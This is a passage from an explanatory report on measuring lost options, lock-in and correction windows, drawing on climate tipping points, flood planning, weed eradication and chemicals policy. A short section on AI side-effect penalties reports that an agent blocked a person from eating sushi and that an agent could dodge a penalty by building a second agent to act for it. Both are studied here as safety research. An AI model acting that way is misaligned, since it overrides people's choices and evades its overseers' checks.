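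Viability analysis requires a model of the system, and the amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of variables. It suits a lake or an aquifer better than a labour market. It also requires value judgements, because somebody has to decide which conditions are acceptable. But this is often easier than choosing a set of weights, and for drinking water the law may already set the acceptable conditions.

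### Measures for artificial agents

Between about 2018 and 2020, AI researchers tried to express the loss of options as a number that a machine could calculate itself. They were working on agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. An agent rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed penalizing an agent for making states harder to reach, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). The reachability of a state is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent needs to get there and γ is a discount factor below 1, so a state the agent can never reach scores zero. The penalty is the average fall in reachability across all states, compared with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

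This measure counts delays as well as outright losses. If γ is 0.9 a year and each of the city's five water sources was originally one year away, each had a reachability of 0.9. After adoption, both kinds of well are gone. The reservoir and the river are still a year away, but the companies have dismissed their pipe-laying crews, so connecting a desalination plant would take ten years and its reachability falls to 0.35. The average drops from 0.9 to 0.43, a loss of 52 per cent, compared with 40 per cent under the simple count.

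The choice of comparison mattered. When the researchers compared the world with its starting state, agents had a reason to block changes they had not caused. In one test, an agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, because eating is irreversible. The same mistake is possible in technology policy. If rising seas would have ruined the private wells anyway, their loss should not be attributed to the lining, so the "before" figure has to describe the future without the technology rather than the present day.

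Alexander Turner and colleagues replaced the list of states with a list of goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, in either direction. In formal terms the penalty is proportional to

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could achieve goal i after taking action a, or after doing nothing (∅), in situation s. The penalty therefore also discourages an agent from gaining power it doesn't need. In 2020 Turner and colleagues tested it in SafeLife, a large simulated world, and found that a single randomly generated goal was enough to prevent many side effects at a modest cost in performance.

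Critics found loopholes in these penalties. Stuart Armstrong, for instance, showed that an agent might avoid them by building a second agent to act on its behalf, which leaves its own abilities looking unchanged. Developers of language models have since relied mainly on human feedback and written principles rather than explicit penalties of this kind.

Turner's idea is probably more useful to a regulator. Nobody can list every future state of a city, but officials could choose a dozen tasks that people might one day care about, such as supplying water in a drought or fighting a large fire, and ask engineers each year how well the city could still do each one. People could dispute the choice of tasks, as they could the choice of weights, but outsiders could at least understand it easily.

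### Measuring lock-in

Lock-in is often easier to observe than a set of possible futures, because companies keep records of their equipment and contracts.

Installed capital is the obvious first measure, but its book value can mislead. If a water company spent 50 million dollars on thin pipes that last 40 years, it would still have 37.5 million to write off after ten. That money is spent whether or not the company switches, so the figure indicates how hard the company will resist switching more than what switching would cost society. A better indicator compares the running cost of the existing equipment with the full cost of a replacement. If an old coal plant produces electricity for 30 dollars a megawatt-hour and a new wind farm would cost 45, including construction, the owner will keep the coal plant until something closes the 15-dollar gap.

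Climate researchers also calculate *committed emissions*, the carbon dioxide that existing equipment would release if its owners ran it for the rest of its normal life. They multiply each plant's annual emissions by its remaining years and add up the results. A power station that emits 4 million tonnes a year and has 25 years left has committed emissions of 100 million tonnes.

*Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong et al., 2019) puts the world total at about 658 billion tonnes, more than the 420 to 580 billion it gives as the remaining budget for limiting warming to 1.5 °C. The estimate ranges from 226 to 1,479 billion, depending on how long and how intensively owners use the equipment. "Committed" is therefore a strong word, since governments can also close a power station early. The figure is an estimate of what existing equipment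 will emit if nobody does. It is still a valuable warning because it rises when a plant opens, decades before most of the plant's emissions.

A technology can also lock people in when they depend on a supplier. Bellanca (2026), in *When Frontiers Do Not Convert*, a theoretical working paper, proposes a measure of how open the channels for using a technology are. Each channel s has a share of use π and a closure score κ between 0 and 1, which reflects switching costs, restrictive contracts, secrecy and similar barriers. Openness, which Bellanca calls contestability, is

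D = 1 − Σ πₛκₛ.

Suppose three firms line the city's pipes. The largest has 60 per cent of the work and a closure score of 0.9, because only its own crews can remove its polymer. The other two have 30 and 10 per cent, with scores of 0.4 and 0.2. D is then 1 − (0.54 + 0.12 + 0.02), or 0.32.

Openness is of little use if nobody can act on a mistake, so Bellanca multiplies D by a correction capacity C, which includes audit rights and the power to reverse an installation. Monitoring alone doesn't count, because a firm can collect a lot of data about its customers' problems without giving anyone the authority to fix them. More technology improves what a society can do only if D × C exceeds ψ/(λ + ψ), where λ is the gain per unit of use in open, correctable channels and ψ is the damage per unit in closed ones. With a gain of 3 and a damage of 1, the threshold is 0.25. If C is 0.5, the city scores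 0.16 and further lining leaves it worse off. Raising C to 0.9 would lift the score to 0.29, and further lining would then leave the city better off.

The formula is useful because it shows which facts a regulator would need, but Bellanca has no data for any of them, and the closure score combines several different barriers into one number. The formula can also miss a worsening trend if the market shares are out of date. If the most closed supplier's share grows from 60 to 80 per cent, leaving the others at 15 and 5, D falls to 0.21, but an official using last year's shares would still report 0.32. Averages also hide bottlenecks, since a small supplier of a part that nobody else makes may carry little of the traffic and still be able to stop all of it.

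Bellanca's most useful point for policy is about *hysteresis*, in which a system follows a different path on the way out than on the way in. Suppose the water companies dismiss their pipe-laying crews once the lining covers 40 per cent of the network, and would hire new ones only if coverage fell below 15 per cent. At 30 per cent coverage, switching back is fairly easy if coverage has not yet reached 40 per cent, because the crews are still there, but harder if it has fallen from above 40 per cent, because they are gone. In Bellanca's model, this difference appears only if some assets reopen at a lower level of adoption than the one at which they closed. Researchers could check whether this happens by studying industries that have already retreated from a technology. Where it does, a regulator who finds 30 per cent coverage also needs to know how high coverage has been before.

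## How can the time left for correction be measured?

Counts of open options and records of lock-in describe a society's position on a given day. To know whether it can still respond in time, a regulator has to compare the correction window T with the reaction time τ. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, did this for global warming. They were concerned with tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change in an ice sheet, forest or ocean current feeds on itself. They defined an emergency as

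E = p × D × τ/T,

where p is the probability of the bad outcome and D is the damage it would do. Insurers define risk as p × D, and the ratio τ/T adds urgency. Once the ratio exceeds 1, they wrote, "we have lost control".

Lenton and colleagues estimated that reaching net zero emissions would take 30 years at best, and argued that the time left to prevent tipping (T) might already have shrunk towards zero. In that case, people may no longer be able to prevent some ice sheets from collapsing, but they could still affect how fast the ice melts. The melting could take 10,000 years at 1.5 °C of warming, but less than 1,000 years above 2 °C. Each outcome therefore needs its own T, because it can become too late to save an ice sheet long before it is too late to slow its loss.

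The ratio works better as a test than as a multiplier. Doubling it doubles E, whether it rises from 0.2 to 0.4, which leaves plenty of time, or from 0.6 to 1.2, which removes any chance of a timely response. Above 1, E keeps growing even though prevention no longer works and people should turn to limiting the damage. The ratio also doesn't show how much time there is to spare. A three-day response to a four-day window and a three-year response to a four-year window both score 0.75, but the first leaves a spare day and the second a spare year.

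### What the reaction time consists of

Suppose farms around a lake wash 90 tonnes of phosphorus into it each year, and the amount rises by 2.5 tonnes a year. Above 100 tonnes, algae gradually take over, and once they have done so the lake stays murky even if the inflow falls somewhat. The inflow will reach 100 tonnes in 48 months, which gives a first estimate of T. The reaction time has four parts:

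| Stage | What happens | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Inspectors confirm the first suspicious reading | 6 |
| Decision | The water authority consults farmers and adopts a rule | 10 |
| Implementation | Farmers plant strips of reeds along the streams | 14 |
| Taking effect | The reeds grow until the inflow stops rising | 6 |
| Total | | 36 |

The ratio τ/T starts at 36/48, or 0.75. If nobody acts, T falls by a month every month while τ stays at 36, so after a year the ratio is 36/36, or 1. If the inspectors start immediately, τ and T fall at the same rate, and the authority keeps its twelve spare months.

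Officials can also use the breakdown to see where they could save time. If the authority had agreed on the rule beforehand, τ would fall to 26 months, leaving 22 months to spare instead of 12. Weekly sampling might shorten detection, but more money would not make the reeds grow much faster. An official who counted only until farmers planted the last reeds would put τ at 30 months and overestimate the spare time by six months.

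T does not always shrink by one month each month. If new farms doubled the yearly increase to 5 tonnes, the threshold would be 24 months away instead of 48, and the ratio would jump to 1.5 even though the authority had not delayed.

### When nobody knows how long the window is

Suppose scientists think that T is equally likely to be 24 or 72 months. The average is 48, so the ratio based on averages is 0.75, which suggests there is ample time. But there is an even chance that the response will arrive a year too late. If T were equally likely to be 42 or 54 months, the average would be the same and the response would always be in time. Averaging the possible ratios does not help much either. In the first example, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, and their average of 1.0 doesn't show that the response is as likely to be late as in time.

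The authority needs to know P(T < τ), the probability that the window closes before the response takes effect. This probability can rise abruptly. In the case where 42 or 54 months are left, a year of inaction reduces the time to 30 or 42 months and raises the probability of being too late from zero to one half.

The reaction time is uncertain too. Suppose τ is equally likely to be 30 or 42 months, and T is equally likely to be 36, 48 or 60. The response comes too late only if τ is 42 and T is 36, which has a one in six chance if the two are independent. They may not be, since a run of wet years could wash more phosphorus into the lake and also keep farmers from planting. If the short window always came with the slow response, the chance would double to one in three.

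P(T < τ) can also replace the ratio in the formula for an emergency. If p is the chance of the bad outcome when nobody responds, then p × D × P(T < τ) is the expected damage that a response started today would be too late to prevent. Unlike E, it never exceeds the total expected damage, p × D.

For real systems, the ranges can be very wide. Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues (2026), in *The implications of overshooting 1.5 °C on Earth system tipping elements*, review estimates for the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northwards. Its threshold could lie between 1.4 and 8 °C of warming, and its collapse could take between 15 and 300 years. Any single value of T calculated from these ranges would depend mostly on which figures the analyst chose.

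### Why crossing a threshold need not close the window

The first estimate of T for the lake assumed that its fate is settled once the inflow passes 100 tonnes. But algae take time to spread, and the lake can recover if the inflow falls back soon enough. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how soon that is. A system avoids tipping if

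k × R × L² ≤ 16,

where R is the greatest distance above the threshold, L is the time spent above it, and k measures how quickly the system responds. Doubling the time above the threshold therefore cuts the safe distance to a quarter.

The number 16 comes from a simple model of what happens near the threshold. Let x be the state of the system, with higher values closer to collapse, and let time t be zero when the pressure peaks. Then

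dx/dt = m(R − ct² + fx²).

The term R − ct² is how far the pressure is above the threshold, which rises to R and then falls. The term fx² is the feedback that can push the system into collapse, and m sets the overall speed. On the boundary between recovery and collapse, x grows linearly with time, x = t√(c/f). Substituting this into the equation gives √(c/f) = mR. The pressure stays above the threshold for a time L = 2√(R/c). Combining these results gives 4m²f × R × L² = 16, so the constant k is 4m²f.

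Scientists can estimate k before the crossing. They measure how fast the system recovers from small disturbances, square that rate, and divide it by the distance to the threshold. Suppose that when the inflow is 90 tonnes, a small bloom of algae fades at a rate of 0.5 a year, which removes about 40 per cent of it in the first year. Then k is 0.25/10, or 0.025, and the lake can withstand these overshoots:

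| Peak above the threshold | Longest safe time above it |
|---|---|
| 2.5 tonnes | 16 years |
| 5 tonnes | 11.3 years |
| 10 tonnes | 8 years |
| 20 tonnes | 5.7 years |

If the inflow kept rising by 2.5 tonnes a year for four years after the crossing and then fell at the same rate, it would peak 10 tonnes above the threshold and drop back below it eight years after the crossing. The authority would therefore have about 96 months to start reducing the inflow, twice the first estimate. The formula assumes a rounded peak, but a pointed one makes little difference. The longer window is available only if the inflow can fall that fast. If phosphorus already in the soil kept leaching for decades, starting the reduction in month 96 would be too late.

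The relation is easy to invert by mistake. The 2026 review by Ritchie and colleagues states that doubling the peak requires cutting the time to a quarter, from 100 years to 25, but the formula gives a safe time of about 71 years. A planner who used 25 years would give up on a system that still had decades left.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber tested the law on a model of the Indian summer monsoon, which shuts down if the region reflects too much sunlight. In the model, the boundary between recovery and shutdown lies where R × L² is about 4.4. The monsoon recovered from overshoots with values of 0.6 and 2.4, and shut down at 5.3. The law holds when the pressure changes slowly and the overshoot is small. Random disturbances blur the boundary and can tip a system that never crosses its threshold.

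### How long the climate can stay above 1.5 °C

Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025), in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*, applied this theory to parts of the climate system such as coral reefs, ice sheets and the Amazon rainforest. They took published estimates of each element's threshold and response time, and calculated how many elements would most likely tip on different paths:

| Peak warming | If warming stabilises at the peak | If warming exceeds 1.5 °C for only 100 years |
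|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 4 to 7 | 2 to 4 |
| 3 °C | 8 to 11 | About 4 |

The windows of individual elements differ enormously. On the central estimates, Greenland's ice sheet would not tip until warming had exceeded 1.5 °C for more than 10,000 years, whereas coral reefs could withstand only a small overshoot lasting decades. The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Every element has a fold, a threshold at which its present stable state disappears.
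- Temperature rises and falls symmetrically, although earlier tests with less regular paths agreed well with the theory.
- The elements do not affect one another, except as far as the published thresholds already include such effects.
- The published thresholds describe long-run equilibrium, although some may come from simulations that were still changing.
- Average global warming is a good measure of the pressure on every element.

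The third assumption probably makes the results too optimistic. *'Every 0.1C' of overshoot above 1.5C increases risk of crossing tipping points* (Tandon, 2024) reports on a study of four linked elements in which the risk grew with both the peak and the length of the overshoot. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) extends the inverse-square law to a slow system that temporarily pushes a faster one over its threshold. A weaker link between the two makes recovery more likely, but the effect of the slow system's speed depends on how the link works. Slower change helps the faster system recover if the push comes from the slow system's rate of change, as when melting ice in Greenland pours fresh water into the Atlantic. But it prolongs the overshoot and makes recovery less likely if the push comes from the slow system's state. An overshoot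 caused by another system would be harder to cut short, because people would have to restrain a system that was itself collapsing.

According to the 2026 review, rapid change can also tip some systems even before they reach a threshold, because they can't adjust fast enough. The Atlantic circulation has done this in several models. For such a system, a quick, short overshoot can be worse than a slower, longer one, and the inverse-square law would understate the risk.

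The path in the bottom right of the table is also out of reach in practice. The review considers it infeasible to remove enough carbon to bring warming from 3 °C back to 1.5 °C within a century, and puts the highest peak from which a return by 2100 looks feasible at about 1.8 °C. Current policies lead to about 2.6 °C. The calculation is good evidence that crossing a threshold does not settle the outcome, but it does not show that people have the means to use the extra time.

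There may be no extra time for coral reefs. The 2025 paper found that every element might avoid tipping if warming stayed above 1.5 °C for less than 30 years and peaked below 2.5 °C. The 2026 review uses newer estimates, which put the reefs' threshold at about 1.2 °C, and treats their loss as virtually certain even if warming stabilises at 1.5 °C. CICERO, a Norwegian climate research centre, puts current warming at about 1.4 °C and expects reefs on any meaningful scale to disappear unless warming falls to about 1 °C or below very quickly.

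### Measuring a window in hectares

Governments have tried to eradicate many invasive species, and their records provide evidence from real attempts at reversal. In 2002 Rejmánek and Pitcairn analysed 53 infestations of 18 weed species that California tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. The state counted an infestation as eradicated after three consecutive years without a single plant.

| Area when surveyed | Infestations | Eradicated | Average hours of work if eradicated | Average hours so far if ongoing |
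|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 15 | 13 (87%) | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1 to 1 hectare | 7 | 3 (43%) | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1 to 100 hectares | 14 | 5 (36%) | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101 to 1,000 hectares | 13 | 3 (23%) | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 hectares | 4 | 0 | – | 42,751 |

At the paper's rough rate of 96 dollars an hour, eradicating one of the smallest infestations cost about 6,000 dollars. The state had spent about 4 million dollars on each of the largest and had not eradicated any of them. The other campaigns were still under way, so the percentages may understate eventual success.

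The area figures also need care, because in all three successes above 100 hectares the weeds were so scattered that crews treated less than one hectare. A dense infestation of the same extent would probably have been much harder to remove. The invented salt-tolerant grass, at forty hectares in its first summer, would already be in the size range where California had eradicated only 5 of 14 infestations.

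To turn hectares into T, a regulator needs to know how fast the weed spreads. An infestation that starts at 0.1 hectares and doubles every year passes one hectare after 3.3 years, 100 hectares after ten and 1,000 after 13.3. If it doubles every two years, each of these times is twice as long. The window has no sharp end because the chance of success falls as the weed spreads, so someone has to decide how low that chance can get before the infestation no longer counts as correctable.

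A larger study, *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (Pluess, Cannon and colleagues, 2012), examined 136 campaigns against invasive insects, plants and plant diseases, of which 49 per cent succeeded. It tested whether success depended on the extent of the infestation, the time before the campaign began, knowledge of the species, or an island location. Only extent had a significant effect, which seems at first to contradict the idea that reaction time matters. Campaigns against a single local outbreak succeeded more often than regional or national ones, though 32 per cent of national campaigns succeeded.

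Delay did not predict success even when Pluess and colleagues tested it alone, so controlling for the extent of the infestation, which grows with delay, can't fully explain why it had no apparent effect. A better explanation may be that the campaigns involved 75 species that spread at very different rates. A year's delay uses up most of the window for a fast-flying beetle but very little of it for a shrub whose seeds fall close by, so τ predicts little without the T for that species. Delay also varied little, since authorities began 74 per cent of the campaigns within a year. The measured delay ended when a campaign began, so it left out the time the campaign needed to work.

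The type of organism matters too. Pluess and colleagues cite a database that lists 784 successful and 88 failed attempts to remove vertebrates such as rats from islands. In the Galápagos, by contrast, only 4 of 30 projects against invasive plants succeeded. Seeds may lie in the soil for years, whereas a hunter can tell when the last goat is dead. *Elimination of plants at the site scale* links the chance of removing a plant within a given time to factors such as how long its seeds survive, how much of the year inspectors can see it, and how soon it reproduces. Such estimates are close to what a regulator needs for P(T < τ), because they give the probability of finishing by a given date.

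### Warnings from slower recovery

The rate at which a system recovers from small disturbances helps to determine k, and it also underlies the best-known statistical warning of a tipping point. As a system approaches certain kinds of threshold, it recovers more and more slowly, which scientists call critical slowing down. A lake that used to clear within a week of a storm might take a month. Each reading then resembles the previous one more closely, which raises the autocorrelation, and new disturbances arrive before earlier ones have faded, which raises the variance. An observer can calculate both from a long series of measurements without a model of the lake. If the method worked reliably, it would be a general-purpose gauge of how close a system is to tipping.

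In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested this warning signal on honeybee colonies, which can collapse within a year or two of a mite infestation. They separated three requirements that people often conflate. The colony must be capable of the kind of collapse that slowing down precedes, the available measurements must be good enough to detect the slowing, and the signal must distinguish colonies that will collapse from those that won't.

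The colonies met the first requirement in theory, because in mathematical models rising deaths among foraging bees led to a collapse that slowing down should precede. The second requirement was harder to meet. In simulations with 10,000 days of data, more than 27 years, all the indicators eventually became statistically significant, but practical monitoring programmes have far shorter records. Measurements from real hives did show trends that looked like slowing down, but these were of little use for telling doomed colonies from survivors. A fall in average temperature was a slightly better predictor, though still a modest one.

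Suppose 20 of a beekeeper's 100 colonies will collapse, and a warning signal with limited discrimination appears in 60 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the survivors. The signal flags 12 colonies that will collapse and 32 that will survive, and misses 8 that will collapse. A colony's estimated chance of collapse rises from 20 per cent to 27 with a warning and falls to 14 without one. A warning might justify opening a hive to look for mites, but not destroying it.

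Some alarms are missed because a system has many interacting parts, and an instrument may track one that stays stable while the danger grows elsewhere. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that such stable behaviour can mask the rise in variance and autocorrelation, and concludes that the absence of a clear signal is no evidence that a tipping point is far away. Sudden shocks can also push a system past its tipping point without any slowing beforehand. The signals can also fail in systems that are out of equilibrium, such as ice sheets, which are among the slowest to respond and so have some of the longest windows for correction after crossing a threshold. The 2026 climate review adds that no comparable technique can show that a system has crossed its threshold but not yet tipped, the period when, under the inverse-square law, there is extra time for correction.

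Measurement error alone can make that extra time very hard to estimate. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber approximate the recovery rate by (1 − a)/Δt, where a is the autocorrelation and Δt is the time between readings. If monthly readings from the lake have an autocorrelation of 0.96, the recovery rate is 0.48 a year, and the lake can withstand 8.3 years above the threshold with a peak of 10 tonnes. At 0.94 the time falls to 5.6 years, and at 0.98 it rises to 16.7. The standard error of the autocorrelation is roughly √((1 − a²)/n) for n readings, so even ten years of monthly sampling would leave an error of about 0.026, too large for the authority to rule out any of the three estimates.

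## When should a response be stepped up, and by how much?

A response takes time to work, so a regulator who waits until correction is about to fail has waited too long. If correction fails at time t* and a response takes time τ to work, the latest safe time to start it is t* − τ.

Regulators can rarely observe t*, but they can restate the rule as a threshold for something they can observe. Suppose 5 per cent of a country's farms use a new soil additive, and the share doubles every year. Reversal becomes infeasible at 40 per cent, because the firms that make the alternative will have closed. The share will reach 10 per cent in one year, 20 in two and 40 in three. If τ is 24 months, the regulator has to start when the share reaches 10 per cent, one year from now.

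If the share doubles every six months instead, 24 months contain four doublings, and halving 40 per cent four times gives 2.5 per cent. The share passed that level six months ago and will reach 40 per cent in 18 months, six months before the response takes effect. The share today is 5 per cent in both cases, so the regulator needs to know the growth rate as well as the level.

In general, the trigger is L × 2^(−τ/d), where L is the share at which reversal becomes infeasible and d is the doubling time. With L at 40 per cent, it takes these values:

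| Reaction time | Share doubles every 12 months | Share doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 28% | 20% |
| 12 months | 20% | 10% |
| 24 months | 10% | 2.5% |
| 36 months | 5% | 0.6% |

Each response therefore needs its own trigger, and slower responses need earlier triggers. A regulator who has missed one trigger may still have time for a faster response. If the share doubles every six months, a ban on new sales that takes six months to impose would hold it at about 10 per cent. That would keep reversal feasible while officials organised the slower work of removal.

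The regulator also loses time between surveys. If the share doubles yearly and inspectors count farms once a year, they could find 9.9 per cent in one count, which would not trigger a response, and almost 20 per cent in the next. To be sure of acting in time, the regulator would have to set the trigger at 5 per cent, which is today's level.

Growth usually slows as a market fills, so the trigger can be set later. If the ratio of users to non-users, rather than the number of users, doubles each year, the trigger rises to about 14 per cent. But if growth doesn't slow, a regulator who waits for 14 per cent will be six months late.

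### Signposts and lead times

Flood planners already use this timing rule in dynamic adaptive policy pathways, the method that Doorn considered. Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018) explain in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate* that planners find the latest moment to commit to a new defence by taking the point when the current one will fail and subtracting the lead time, the time needed to study, prepare and build the new one. Planners in the Delta Programme, the Dutch national flood and freshwater programme, also allowed for lead time in calculating when to switch measures, according to *Adaptive Planning Approaches for Coastal Climate Adaptation*.

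Lead time is shorter than τ because it excludes the time needed to detect a change. Lead time also depends on what has already been built. Engineers can raise a dike quickly if its foundations can bear the added weight, but they need longer if they must demolish something first.

Planners watch indicators called signposts. Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish signposts for outside conditions, such as sea level, from those for performance, such as flood damage. Outside conditions often show a change earlier and more clearly because they are closer to its source. Flood damage depends on many other things, but it may do more to persuade the people who have to act.

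A good signpost, on their account, is measurable, timely, reliable, convincing to decision-makers and connected to an institution that can respond. A regulator could meet the first three conditions with better instruments, but the last two depend on politics and organisation.

Planners can also respond to a weak signal without starting to build. When signs emerged that the sea might rise faster than in the Delta Programme's scenarios, the programme commissioned more research and left its construction schedule unchanged.

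### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's flood plan is the best-documented example of this approach. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, adopted it after rejecting a single large upgrade that might have turned out to be unnecessary. The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) instead lists ten "triggers for change" for officials to monitor:

- mean sea level
- peak surge tides
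- peak river flows
- the condition of flood defences
- how often the Thames Barrier and other barriers close, and how reliable they are
- the amount and value of development
- erosion and deposition
- the area of intertidal habitat
- land-use planning
- public and institutional attitudes to flood risk

Most of these are signposts, and few have a critical value. Among those that do, the clearest is the number of times a year that operators close the Barrier, a row of steel gates they raise against high tides. The plan assumes a maximum of 50 closures a year on average. More than that would leave operators too little time to maintain the gates. Higher walls upstream would help, because operators could then let more high tides through.

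The Thames Estuary 2100 plan was based on a sea-level rise of 90 centimetres by 2100, but the Environment Agency's five-year review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), describes it as adaptable to a rise of 2.7 metres. To keep later choices open, the plan recommends reserving land for possible defences and building foundations that can carry higher walls, and it accepts that this costs more at first.

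The Agency checks the indicators every five years and revises the whole plan every ten. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), its ten-year monitoring review, explains that the planned heights of the defences stay the same and only the dates move. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives the new dates:

| Action | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
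|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Raise defences downstream | By 2040, with 5 years for planning | By 2040, with 10 to 15 years for planning |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Have the new arrangement working | By 2070 | By 2070 |

Only the first change reflects a shorter window. For the other two, the Agency kept the final deadline but allowed more time for the work, so a regulator who tracked only the sea would have missed them. Planning for the downstream defences now has to start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035. The Agency also now allows 30 years, up from 20, between choosing a new barrier and having it in operation.

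The upstream deadline also shows the value of acting on a forecast. In 2021 the Agency had found no statistically significant rise in the number of closures. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a model that estimates how often operators will have to close the gates by simulating many possible futures with different tides, storm surges and river flows. Its results led the Agency to bring the deadline forward by 15 years. If the Agency had waited for a clear trend in closures, it would have lost part of that time.

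The planned date for replacing the Barrier, 2070, may still be too late. In August 2026 the IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* relayed a Financial Times report in which officials put the replacement between 2050 and 2060. According to Rosanes's *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, they said a replacement "could be needed" by then because operators had used the gates more than expected and the structure had deteriorated faster. If the officials are right and the work takes 30 years, the Agency should choose a design between 2020 and 2030, so the trigger may already have passed.

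### False alarms and missed alarms

Operators closed the Thames Barrier 50 times from mid-2013 to mid-2014, but only two other years up to 2020 had more than ten closures. A trigger of 50 closures in any single year would therefore have given a false alarm. The limit avoids this because it applies to the average, but a ten-year average lags about five years behind a steady trend, and that lag adds to τ.

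Any threshold involves this trade. A lower one produces more false alarms, and a higher one more missed alarms. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed one and p the probability that the danger is real. Stepping up the response is worthwhile if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means that

p > F/(F + M).

Suppose a false alarm about the invented pipe lining would cost 10 million dollars, and a missed alarm would cost 40 million if the city could clean the groundwater afterwards. The regulator should then act once the probability of contamination exceeds 20 per cent. If nobody could clean the water and a missed alarm cost 200 million, the threshold would fall to just under 5 per cent.

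The regulator still has to turn this probability into a reading. Suppose that after a year, harmless linings give an average reading of 10 units and harmful ones 20, with a standard deviation of 5 in both cases. One lining in five is harmful. The trigger with the lowest expected cost is then:

| Case | F | M | Best trigger | False alarms among harmless linings | Missed alarms among harmful linings |
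|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city can clean the water | 10 | 40 | 15 units | 16% | 16% |
| Nobody can clean the water | 10 | 200 | 11 units | 42% | 4% |
| Nobody can clean the water, and the intervention is also hard to undo | 50 | 200 | 15 units | 16% | 16% |

If the damage is irreversible, the trigger drops by four units, so the regulator has to tolerate many more false alarms. If the intervention is also hard to undo, the trigger moves back up. In this example it returns exactly to where it started, because the losses from failing to act and from acting needlessly have both risen fivefold.

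Better measurement reduces both kinds of error. If the regulator averaged two independent readings and kept the trigger at 15, each error rate would fall from 16 per cent to 8. But if inspectors take one reading a year, waiting for the second uses up a year of the correction window. Taking two samples in the same month would be quicker, although their measurement errors might then be related.

Checking often creates more chances to be wrong. A trigger with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over ten years, if the errors are independent. People who have seen a few false alarms may stop responding.

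The formula also favours a graduated set of responses over a single all-or-nothing one. Extra sampling that costs 1 million dollars, and would give the regulator time to avert the 200 million loss, is worthwhile once the probability of that loss reaches about half a per cent. An expensive moratorium needs much stronger evidence. The regulator can therefore set lower trigger thresholds for cheap, reversible responses.

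### Matching the response to the kind of risk

Risk researchers have tried to base the kind of response on more than the size and probability of the damage. In *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002), Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn also consider how uncertain the estimates are, how far the damage would spread, how long it would last and how long it would take to appear. They treat persistence and reversibility as separate criteria. The silting of a harbour, for example, is persistent but reversible if people can dredge the harbour.

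Klinke and Renn name six classes of risk after figures from Greek mythology:

| Class | Typical features | Example | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Huge damage, low probability | Large dams | Risk assessment |
| Cyclops | Huge damage, unknown probability | Earthquakes | Risk assessment |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both uncertain | Some genetically modified organisms | Precaution |
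| Pandora | Widespread, persistent and irreversible damage | Long-lived organic pollutants | Precaution |
| Cassandra | Probable and severe damage, after a long delay | Climate change | Public discussion |
| Medusa | Little damage, great public alarm | Electromagnetic fields | Public discussion |

The pipe lining would belong with Pandora, and the phone mast that an Australian council refused in 2006 with Medusa. The scheme's advice is useful for the mast, because residents who distrust a safety standard need to be heard more than they need a lower limit.

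The scheme is less useful for deciding when to act. Its classes don't account for how much time is left, so a Pandora risk with fifty years left gets the same general advice as one with five. This is a particular problem for Cassandra risks. Public discussion may be the right way to win support for acting against them, but it takes time, and the delay before the harm appears can hide how little time is left.

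### Restricting chemicals for persistence alone

A simpler proposal uses persistence alone as the trigger. Ian Cousins and colleagues argued in *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?* (2019) that authorities should restrict a highly persistent chemical even if nobody has shown it to be toxic. European chemicals law has usually required another property as well, such as toxicity or a tendency to build up in living things.

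The argument rests on simple arithmetic. If a factory releases E tonnes a year of a substance with a half-life of h years, the amount in the environment approaches

E × h / ln 2, or about 1.44 × E × h.

Suppose a factory releases 10 tonnes of a substance a year. If the substance has a half-life of 60 days, the stock in the environment levels off at 2.4 tonnes, and less than 2 per cent of it remains a year after the factory stops. If the half-life is 20 years, the stock climbs towards 289 tonnes, and half of the accumulated stock remains 20 years after the factory stops. If toxicologists discover a harmful effect late, stopping releases would end most exposure to the first substance within months, but exposure to the second would continue for decades.

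Persistence is a practical trigger because chemists can often estimate it in a laboratory before a product is widely used. Toxic effects are harder to rule out because there are so many organs, species and mixtures to test. Persistence therefore fits Collingridge's advice to judge how hard a technology would be to correct, without having to predict its harm first.

But persistence measures how long a substance would remain, not how much damage it would do. Glass, for example, lasts a very long time and is mostly harmless. Durability is also often the reason people buy a material, and a substitute that breaks down may need replacing more often. In separate work on the fluorinated chemicals known as PFAS, Cousins and colleagues address part of this problem by proposing to phase out non-essential uses. Someone then has to decide which uses are essential, and makers and buyers will often disagree.

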